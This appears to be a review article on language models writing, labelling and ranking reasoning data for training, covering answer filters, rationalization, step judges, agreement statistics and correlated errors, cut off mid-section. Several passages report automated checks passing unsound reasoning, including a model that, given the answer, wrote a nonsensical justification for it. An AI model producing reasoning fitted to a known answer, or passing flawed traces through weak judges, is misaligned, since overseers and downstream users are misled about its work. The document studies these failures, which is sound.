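# Language models as annotators of reasoning data: agreement with experts, the spread of errors, and correction by preferences and review

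## What language models do when they annotate reasoning data

Language models learn to solve problems in mathematics, medicine and programming partly by training on worked solutions. People wrote the early collections of these, at high cost. Developers now use strong language models to write solutions, mark them as right or wrong, and pick the better of two. A language model that does any of this work is an *annotator model*.

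A *reasoning trace* is the written steps that lead to an answer. Older papers call it a "rationale", and many call it a "chain of thought". The *teacher* is the model whose outputs become training data, and the *student* is the model that trains on them. *Distillation* is training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs.

Language models annotate reasoning data because qualified people are expensive and few. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, note that experts who can check a medical trace step by step are scarce, which makes traces written by a teacher model attractive. The same scarcity means that hardly anyone checks those traces. How well models replace experts depends on how closely their annotations match an expert's and on how their mistakes affect the student models trained on them.

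### Origins

The basic method dates from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started with GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples, and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. GPT-J wrote a trace and an answer for every question, and the researchers kept the traces that ended in the correct answer. Where the model had failed, they gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, and repeated the cycle until scores stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, against 60.0% for GPT-J trained on answers alone and 73.0% for a model thirty times larger.

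In *STaR*, one model was both teacher and student. A year later, *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) used separate models for these roles. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, wrote labels and traces, and much smaller T5 models learned to produce both. On one benchmark, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on 80% of the available data, beat PaLM prompted with only a few examples.

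The scale has since grown much larger. The collection behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, contains solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its developers selected 8.1 million hard problems with reference answers, counting a problem as hard if GPT-OSS-120B had needed more than 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve it. They used these problems to generate tutoring dialogues, too many for any panel of experts to read. The model playing the pupil received only the problem, while the model playing the tutor also received the reference answer and an instruction never to reveal it. The stored document keeps the pupil's reasoning and the tutor's messages, but not the tutor's reasoning.

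### One problem through three jobs

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small counting problem. A student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course, and the task is to count the possible programmes. With English fixed, there are ten ways to choose three of the other five courses, and only one of them (History, Art, Latin) has no mathematics, so the answer is 9.

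**Writing.** The researchers asked Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, to solve problems like this one step by step, and sampled 64 solutions to each. One trace starts with programmes that include English, Algebra and Geometry, and correctly finds three choices for the fourth course. It then counts three more programmes for "English, Algebra and another mathematics course" and three more for "English, Geometry and another mathematics course", but these are the same three programmes each time. Its total of 9 is still correct, because the cases it should have counted, Algebra without Geometry and Geometry without Algebra, also have three programmes each. Another trace sets up those cases but calculates the number of ways to choose two courses from three as 6 instead of 3, and ends at 15.

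Teacher models often receive more detailed instructions than "solve this". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the teacher to stop near the midpoint and verify its work, try an alternative route, and end by summarizing why the reasoning is coherent. A trace that follows these instructions will contain sentences that look like checking, whether or not the model checked anything.

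In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), each stored example consists of a fixed instruction to reason step by step, the problem as the user's message, and one teacher trace as the response. *RECAST* (2026), a pipeline for building such datasets, cleans the trace, appends a final-answer line in a standard form, and records whether the answer came from a reference, a pattern match, or another model's reading of the trace.

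**Labelling.** The label that takes the least work to produce covers the whole trace. A program compares the final answer with the reference, so it accepts the double-counting trace and rejects the one that ends at 15. A *step label* marks a single step as correct or not, and usually requires a *judge*, an annotator model that scores outputs instead of writing them. In their prompt, Jiang and colleagues give the judge a medical exam question, its options, the answer key and one step. They ask it for a verdict of correct, error or uncertain with a one-sentence explanation, and instruct it to ignore tone and confidence. In one of their cases, a model picks the right option, D, but while ruling out option C it confuses an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The answer label for the trace is "correct", but the judge labelled this step "error", and two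 clinical experts agreed with the judge.

Showing the judge one step at a time keeps a false claim from getting credit because the overall solution reads smoothly. However, the judge can then miss errors that depend on earlier steps. In the course problem, the step "English, Algebra and another mathematics course: three ways" is a correct count on its own, and is wrong only because an earlier step had already counted those programmes.

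When a question has no reference answer, the judge's verdict may be the only check on a solution. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model samples several solutions to each question and then judges them itself in three stages, with repeated calls at each stage. A solution has to pass every call to enter the training set. More calls make the filter stricter, but they all go to the same model, so a mistake it makes consistently will pass all of them.

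**Ranking.** The judge receives two or more traces for one question and picks the best. The record of two outputs and the verdict is a *preference pair*, which is used to train models with methods such as direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other's. In a variant that NVIDIA lists in a 2026 model card, GPT-OSS-120B writes candidate solutions and the reasoning for choosing among them. The verdict on the two course traces depends on the criterion. A judge that goes by final answers should prefer the double-counting trace, while one that goes by method has good grounds to prefer the trace that ends at 15.

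A ranking also shows only how explanations compare with one another. Zelikman and colleagues showed 20 crowdworkers three explanations for the same correct answer, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the model's explanation to the human one. The researchers did not call this human-level reasoning. The human explanations came from a poor-quality crowdsourced collection in which one sentence about rivers and valleys appeared more than 400 times.

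### What the training loss rewards

Most of this material reaches the student through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to predict the text of given examples, token by token. For a question $x$ and a trace $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the student with parameters $\theta$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is small when the student gives high probability to the token that the teacher wrote. For example, the trace that ends at 15 wrongly says that there are 6 ways to choose two courses from three. If the student gives "6" a probability of 0.2, that token adds $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. In the true first step, the "3" in "3 ways" adds the same amounts at the same probabilities. The gradient is also the same, because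 at each token the push towards the teacher's choice is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for that choice. The formula doesn't include a reference answer or a step label, so copying a false step lowers the loss as much as copying a true one.

The final answer is not treated specially in the sum either. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) writes the joint loss over answer $a$ and trace $r$ as $-\log p_\theta(a, r \mid x)$, which splits into $-\log p_\theta(r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$. In the course problem, the answer is a single digit and the trace is everything else. Hsieh and colleagues used separate losses for the label and the rationale, balanced by a weight $\lambda$, but the rationale loss still trained the model only to imitate the given rationale.

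Before training a small Gemma student with 2 billion parameters, Chandra and colleagues measured its loss on several sets of solutions to competition mathematics problems. The loss was 0.57 on teacher traces with right answers, 0.58 on teacher traces with wrong answers, and 0.59 on traces where the teacher had been told to reason badly and had invented formulas and false lemmas. It was 0.86 on correct solutions written by humans. The loss varied with how familiar the wording was to the student and hardly at all with whether the content was true. These are averages over whole traces, so they could hide a higher loss on the few tokens that introduce an error.

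A student model does not necessarily learn every error in its training data. An error that occurs once in a million traces has little effect, while training reinforces a teacher's habit each time it appears. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists what the student can learn besides facts, including how the teacher breaks up a problem, expresses uncertainty, formats its answers and decides when to stop.

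### How bad reasoning gets past the answer check

The training loss does not depend on whether a trace is true, so developers try to remove false traces before training. They usually use an *answer filter*, which keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the known correct one. Zelikman and colleagues stated the assumption behind this filter, that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that lead to incorrect ones. This is surely right on average, but there are exceptions, and a little arithmetic shows when they matter.

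Suppose a fraction $s$ of a teacher's traces reason soundly and reach the right answer, and the rest are unsound but hit the right answer with probability $g$. The share of unsound traces among those that pass the filter is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

If $s = 0.6$ and each question has five answer options, random guessing gives $g = 0.2$, and about 12% of the kept traces are unsound. For yes-or-no questions, $g$ is 0.5 and the share is 25%. For a question whose answer is a long number, $g$ might be 0.01 and the share falls below 1%. Zelikman and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice. On addition problems, faulty reasoning almost always gave a wrong sum, but on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, chance alone got 20% right and simple word-association tricks about 30%. They warned that yes-or-no questions would yield many poor rationales.

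Repeated sampling makes this problem worse on questions the teacher model cannot solve. If the teacher guesses at random among five options, eight samples include the right answer with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, and every trace kept from such a question is unsound.

Correct answers can follow wrong reasoning in mathematics too, as the double-counting trace shows. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer traces from each of two teachers and found wrong reasoning in four of the ten from Gemma and two of the ten from a Qwen model. Twenty traces are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough to show that such cases are not isolated. In multiple-choice medical questions, the final letter constrains the reasoning even less. Jiang and colleagues looked at 784 exam questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly both before and after distillation. In the pre-distillation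 traces, their judge flagged 22.1% of the steps on which it gave a definite verdict. They stress that the exact figure depends on the judge, but a filter that checked only the answers would have kept all of those traces.

Other common filters remove examples without checking whether they are correct. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA model trained on more than 18 million samples, removed malformed examples and repetitive traces. It also searched for phrases such as "our nation" and "our values", because the reasoning from some teacher models contained nationalistic narratives.

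An answer filter discards the questions the teacher gets wrong, which tend to be the hard ones. *Answer-shown generation* recovers them by giving the teacher the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues called this rationalization. They left the answer out of the stored prompt, so the student trained on the trace as if the model had found it unaided. Ordinary generation samples a trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question. Answer-shown generation samples from $p(r \mid x, a)$, where the answer $a$ is fixed before the reasoning starts.

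Jiang and colleagues used both methods in a single pipeline. Their teacher, a DeepSeek model, answered 10,178 medical exam questions without the key, and they kept traces with the right answer until each question had two. When the teacher gave five wrong answers in a row, they showed it the correct option. This produced 870 of the final 20,356 traces, and the researchers later linked these 870 to part of a rise in the student's false steps. Some developers provide the answer from the start. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), the prompt to GPT-5-mini contains each question, its correct answer, and an instruction to summarize concisely the steps between them.

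The answer filter does not help here, because a teacher that has the answer can print it regardless of its reasoning. In one failure reported by Zelikman and colleagues, the question asks where Billy might be if he has bought coffee and is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The dataset's answer is the train station. The model, which had learned during training that the hinted option is always right, wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and that the answer was therefore the train station.

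A newer check would probably catch that one. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a model writes a trace from the question and the answer, and the trace is kept only if the student model produces the correct answer after reading the question and the trace. This tests whether the reasoning leads to the correct answer, but a trace can pass and still contain a false claim.

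### Three meanings of "quality"

Developers routinely describe datasets like these as high-quality, which can mean at least three things: that the final answers are correct, which a program can check; that the steps are correct, which an expert or a good judge has to check; or that student models trained on the data do well.

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) treat the best dataset as the one that produces the best model. Their dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, with up to 16 answers per question from a teacher model, QwQ-32B. To choose each step of the pipeline, they generated 31,600 examples for every option, trained the same student model on each set, and kept the option whose student scored highest on eight benchmarks. The answer filters they tried were not worth using by this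 test, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites later experiments in which answer checks helped a student with 32 billion parameters and hurt one with 7 billion.

Nobody has to read a trace to run this procedure. The benchmarks score final answers and working code, so a dataset can score best even when its steps are full of errors, as long as those errors don't lead the student to wrong answers. Usefulness in Guha and colleagues' sense may be the right target if people will use only the student's answers, but the steps themselves also matter if a doctor will read the reasoning or another developer will train on it.

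The double-counting trace has a correct answer but incorrect steps, so its quality depends on which of these we judge. The trace that ends at 15 has a wrong answer but a better method. We cannot tell by reading the two traces which would help a student more.

### Measuring agreement on steps

To find out whether a model labels steps as an expert would, researchers have both label the same steps and compare the labels. When errors are rare, the share of steps on which they agree overstates how well the model finds them. Suppose that an expert and a model each flag 10 of 100 steps as wrong, and 5 of the flagged steps are the same. They agree on 90% of the steps, although the model flagged only half of the steps that the expert did.

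| | Expert: wrong | Expert: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Model: correct | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 steps, but the model misses half of the errors, and half of its flags are false alarms.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept to their own rate of flagging but placed the flags at random. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

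$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Both would flag the same step by chance with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and both would pass it with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. So $p_e$ is 0.82, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or 0.44. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A model that called every step correct would also agree with this expert 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

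Kappa has its own drawback because it varies with the error rate. If the expert and the model each flagged 50 of the 100 steps and shared 45, raw agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from an easy dataset and a hard one are therefore not directly comparable. A study that reports only kappa also omits the number developers most need, which is the share of real errors the model caught.

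Experts do not always agree with each other either. Two clinicians labelled 450 steps for Jiang and colleagues and gave the same verdict on 81.6% of them. Their kappa was 0.556, which implies that they would have agreed on about 59% of the steps by chance. A model with a kappa of 0.55 against one of those clinicians would agree with that clinician about as well as the other one did.

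## Labelling studies: how often models agree with experts

A labelling study gives the same items to a model and to experts and compares their labels. Neither side should see the other's labels first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by asking 21 configurations of eight language models for possible diagnoses in 61 case records from a medical journal. When the models saw only the case, at least three of their diagnoses matched the clinician's in 65.8% of runs. This rose to 93.5% when they also saw the clinician's reasoning, although the prompt told them to do their own analysis. Some of the rise occurred because the reasoning helped the models, but a labelling study that let models see the experts' answers first would count copying as agreement.

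The "experts" in these studies range from a urologist with more than 25 years of practice to master's students, and one study used screened crowdworkers. Agreement is highest, above 90%, where a reference answer determines the label, and falls as the label depends more on judgement.

### Labels that a reference answer settles

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether many thousands of mathematics solutions were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had written the solutions. Master's students in science and engineering also marked 1,000 test solutions from each of three datasets, with the reference answers in front of them. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% of solutions to multiple-choice algebra problems, 93.4% for Olympiad problems and 94.8% for Chinese school problems.

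Half of the solutions in each set were correct, so chance agreement is 50% and the kappas are roughly 0.82, 0.87 and 0.90, which is good agreement. GPT-4o mini also labelled training sets of 10,000 solutions. At the same rates, between 520 and 910 of its labels in each set would differ from a student's. The percentages don't show whether the model or the student was wrong. Stronger models would probably do better, since the task is mostly comparing two answers.

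A reference answer helps less when comparing answers with it requires interpretation. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand what speakers imply. A judge compared each trace's final answer with a reference to decide whether the trace could enter the training set. The judge agreed with the consensus of human reviewers on 80 of 100 examples. With so few examples, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

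### Labels that need a specialist

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Experts had already agreed on the labels, and the models received each task's written guidelines. The table shows the best score among four ordinary models and the best among two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

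| Task | Categories | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of contract clause | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Role of a passage in a COVID-19 abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Stance of a statement on monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Relations between entities in financial documents | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Function of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% |

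Models identified 32 types of contract clause far better than seven functions of passages in court decisions, so the number of categories doesn't explain the differences.

Extra reasoning did little to improve accuracy. Telling the four ordinary models to think step by step lowered each one's average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The reasoning models scored somewhat higher on most tasks, but few of the gains were statistically significant. A real gain of a few points can easily go undetected in samples of 200 items, so I read these results as showing no large benefit, though there may be a small one.

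Tseng and colleagues also let models discuss their labels. Three models each gave a label with reasons, and if they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and labelled the item again, for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose, and almost every item ended with a unanimous label. But the models often failed to settle on the correct label even when one of them had started with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, sometimes from right to wrong. Unanimous agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

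All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The study has no figure for how often a single expert matches the experts' consensus, so 74% might be close to one expert's performance or well below it.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied a subtler judgement about why medical reasoning had failed. Llama-3.1-8B answered each exam question ten times, and an automatic pipeline sorted the wrong traces into three types. A counting rule labelled long wrong traces "overthinking" if at least 60% of the answers to that question were right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted the rest into traces with false medical facts and traces with mostly true facts but faulty logic. Two fourth-year clinical students then labelled 500 of the traces without seeing the automatic labels or each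 other's.

The students agreed with the pipeline on 94% of the overthinking traces, 82% of the false-fact traces and 71% of the broken-logic traces. The pipeline used a counting rule to label overthinking, so only the two lower figures measure agreement with a model. Liu had deliberately included many borderline cases, so a random sample would probably have given higher figures.

The students also had limited agreement with each other (kappa 0.61), and they mostly disagreed about whether an error was in the facts or the logic. The two are hard to tell apart. For example, a trace that confuses diluting urine with concentrating it might contain a false belief about the disease or a slip in the argument, and it may not be clear from the text which. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, confirmed only 44.1% of the broken-logic labels.

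### Marking errors in free text

Annotators have even more freedom when they must decide which words to mark. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had models and crowdworkers mark errors in short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. The annotators marked a stretch of text and chose an error category for it, and the models also had to give a reason. In a related task, the annotators marked propaganda techniques in news articles.

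The researchers then checked 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% of the annotations and 50.5% of the stated reasons fully correct. Some of the models' mistakes came from misreading the data, such as a claim that wind measurements were missing when the data included them. The researchers also checked 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and judged 45.3% of them correct.

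This result doesn't establish that the models were better. Half of the models' annotations came from the propaganda task, which was harder and for which the check included no human annotations. The researchers also sampled every error category equally, so rare categories counted for more than they would in ordinary use, and only one person checked each annotation. The result does show that human annotations can be a poor standard. The crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, over a hundred times as much as o3-mini at $3.60.

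The models' correct annotations overlapped with the human ones by only 24% when the category had to match, and by 51% when it didn't. Two annotators can both be right and still disagree when each finds errors the other missed, so a low agreement score on tasks like this may understate how good both are.

### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among experts limits how well agreement with them measures a model's accuracy. Suppose two experts each label 90% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of the steps. A model that was always right would agree with each expert on 90% of the steps, and the expert's mistakes on the other 10% would look like the model's errors.

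Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to separate errors that come from an ambiguous task from errors that come from the model. They used four tasks from education research, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students labelled a sample from each task, and their agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. If people make a certain kind of error at rate $h$ and the model makes it at rate $m$, the method attributes

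$$\frac{h}{h+m}\cdot m$$

to the task and the rest to the model. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the part attributed to the model shrank, while the part attributed to the task moved by less than one point.

Some of this stability, which Xu and colleagues take as support for their method, follows from the formula itself. With $h$ at 20%, a fall in the model's error rate from 40% to 30% lowers the task's part only from 13.3% to 12%. The formula also uses only the error rates, so it doesn't show whether people and the model made errors on the same items. Shared errors would be better evidence that those items are ambiguous.

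### The alternative annotator test

Researchers can't tell from an agreement rate whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining people.

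Suppose that doctors A, B and C and a model mark 100 steps as right or wrong, and we leave out A.

| Labels on a step | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model and A give the same label | 80 | Tie |
| The model and A differ, B and C are split | 4 | Tie |
| The model and A differ, B and C side with the model | 4 | Model is better |
| The model and A differ, B and C side with A | 12 | A is better |

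Ties count for both. The model is at least as good as A on 88 steps, so $\rho_{\text{model}} = 0.88$, and A is at least as good as the model on 96, so $\rho_A = 0.96$. People cost more than models, so the test gives the model an allowance $\varepsilon$, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model wins against A if $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is significantly greater than $\rho_A - \varepsilon$. Here the gap is 0.08 and its standard error is about 0.039, which gives

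$$t = \frac{0.08 - 0.2}{0.039} \approx -3.0,$$

so the model wins. The researcher repeats this with B and then C left out, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

In this example, A was better than the model three times as often as the reverse. With no allowance, $t$ would be about 2.0 in A's favour, which is reasonable evidence that A is the better annotator. A pass therefore means the model is good enough given its price, and whether it passes depends heavily on $\varepsilon$.

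Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. A pass applies only to the task tested. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on judgements about colour but did poorly on shape.

A model that fails isn't always worse than the experts. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts pick the better of two conversations with language models. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the items, while pairs of experts matched each other on 66%. When people disagree this much, it is hard to tell who agrees best with the rest, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that models are unlikely to pass in such cases.

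The standard test has a more serious problem with step labels, because most steps are correct. Suppose each doctor flags 10 of the 100 steps, and a useless model marks every step as correct. The model differs from A on only 10 steps, so the gap between them cannot exceed 0.10. This is well within the allowance of 0.2, so the model passes without finding any errors. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which anyone testing a step judge would need.

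### Inferring the reasons behind human labels

Most human labels come without reasons, which makes it hard to teach a model to label as people do. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate the missing reasons. They gave it an item and the human annotators' guidelines, sampled 16 reasoning traces that each ended in a rating, and kept the first trace whose rating matched the human rating. The items included stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies.

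The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the inferred traces and measured its agreement with people by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across eight rating tasks, the average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281. Leaving ties aside, the model and the people ordered about 64% of pairs the same way, up from 60%. Training on the ratings alone gave an average tau of 0.191, so the traces seem to account for the gain. But on one task, rating how engaging a story is, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

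They also had a model condense the inferred traces into more detailed guidelines, then gave these to four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 without any training. Part of the original disagreement must therefore have come from vague instructions, such as a set of guidelines that defined a middling story as having "some complexity", with no criteria for recognizing it.

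A matching rating doesn't show that the trace matches the annotator's reasoning. As with answer filters, lucky guesses can pass when a model is sampled repeatedly, and 16 random guesses on a five-point scale would include the human rating 97% of the time. The traces were still useful, since the gains were on ratings that the researchers had held back from training.

### Finding the wrong step

Researchers define a wrong step in different ways. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the earliest wrong step in mathematics solutions, with a prompt that did not count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told their judges that any step based on an error is incorrect. In the course-counting problem, the trace that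 ends at 15 finishes by adding 3, 6 and 6. The sum is right but both sixes are wrong, so the step passes under the first prompt and fails under the second. A judge and an expert using different rules would disagree about this step even if both understood the solution perfectly.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) asked human annotators to find the earliest false claim in traces by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under its guidelines, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. In one example from the guidelines, step 2 misstates the height from which an object falls, and a separate mistake in step 7 makes the final answer wrong. The annotators had to mark step 2, even though it did not cause the wrong answer.

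Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps one by one. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The researchers suggest that an early mistake causes later ones, which makes the original hard to pick out.

Simple accumulation could also account for part of the gap. Suppose a judge labels each step wrongly with probability 2%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong label in a trace of 20 steps is

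$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

At 5% per step it is 64%. To find a first error at step 10, the judge has to pass nine correct steps and then catch the error in the tenth. If it passes a correct step 98% of the time and catches an error 80% of the time, its chance of success is $0.98^9 \times 0.8$, or 67%.

A judge's mistakes are probably not independent, since a judge that misunderstands a problem will tend to mislabel several of its steps. In 100 traces of 20 steps each, a 2% error rate gives 40 wrong labels. These would affect about 33 traces if the errors were independent, but only five if they came eight to a trace. A developer therefore can't work out how many traces have faulty labels from the per-step error rate alone.

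Averages can also hide how rarely a model flags errors. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on two sets of mathematics solutions. The models marked 72.9% to 97.1% of the fully correct solutions as correct, but identified the first wrong step in only 4.7% to 10.0% of the flawed ones. A model got no credit if it detected an error but named a neighbouring step, so the second range may understate how often the models detected errors.

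Kohli and colleagues scored every step instead. They tested four models from 2026 on 916 steps from Olympiad mathematics solutions and 305 statements from medical reasoning about 40 real cases in children's urology. A small Qwen model had written the medical reasoning, and two physicians had labelled it.

| Judge | Maths: correct steps accepted | Maths: wrong steps caught | Medicine: sound statements accepted | Medicine: problem statements caught |
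|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 86% | 82% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 46% | 90% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75% | 70% | 93% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99% | 22% | 98% | 15% |

Every judge caught a smaller share of the problems in the medical reasoning than in the mathematical reasoning. Filtering the medical reasoning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have left in 59% of the problematic statements. GPT-5.4-mini caught the most wrong steps in mathematics, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones.

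Part of the medical gap may come from the labels. The physicians could label a statement correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partially true, and Kohli and colleagues counted every label except "correct" as a problem. A judge could reasonably accept a cautious statement that the physicians marked inconclusive. The sample is also small and covers one specialty, and none of the four judges was its maker's strongest model.

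Kohli and colleagues also gave four open-weight models that are not in the table the narrower task of labelling whether earlier statements supported a later one. An algorithm then checked whether each statement could be traced back to the facts of the case. The best version used GPT-OSS-120B and caught 64% of the problem statements in medicine, compared with 21% when the same model judged them directly. But it accepted only 53% of the sound statements, down from 95%.

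### Whether the experts are right, and whether it matters

All of these figures measure agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics benchmarks, then had experts examine the answers marked wrong. The experts traced some of these errors to the models and others to flawed benchmark materials or the automatic grader. After the corrections, the leading benchmarks were nearly saturated. As models improve, a growing share of their disagreements with a reference is likely to come from errors in the reference, which lower the agreement rate even when the model is right.

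Agreement rates also don't measure how much the remaining disagreements matter for training. Liu tested this on a small scale with a simple classifier that predicts the type of failure from a model's internal activity. When Liu randomly flipped 37% of the labels for false facts and broken logic, the classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two fell from 66.3% to 60.7%. It lost about a third of its advantage over guessing (50%), which is a modest loss for so much noise. But random flips partly cancel out, and Liu notes that real disagreements may be more systematic. If a judge always accepts the same false claim, its labels will mark that claim as correct for every student model trained on them.

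## Studies of many models: the errors they share

If a judge always accepts the same false claim, the easiest way to catch the mistake is to ask a second model. But this only helps when the second model doesn't make the same mistake. To find out how often models share mistakes, researchers collect many models' answers to the same questions and compare their errors.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper measures how often a pair chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

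When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, errors matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A regression on HELM data predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they will give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, it predicts about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

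*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a specialist subject. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These figures don't show why the errors match. The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, but exam writers try to include a plausible one, which people often choose too. Some of the counted errors may also come from faults in the test. Among the ten hardest Colombian questions, two asked about a document that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked as making the same error, which raises the measured similarity most among accurate models.

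### How many mistakes a second model catches

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two sources of shared error. Suppose that two models check a set of false claims, and that they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. The share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models err on exactly the same claims. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

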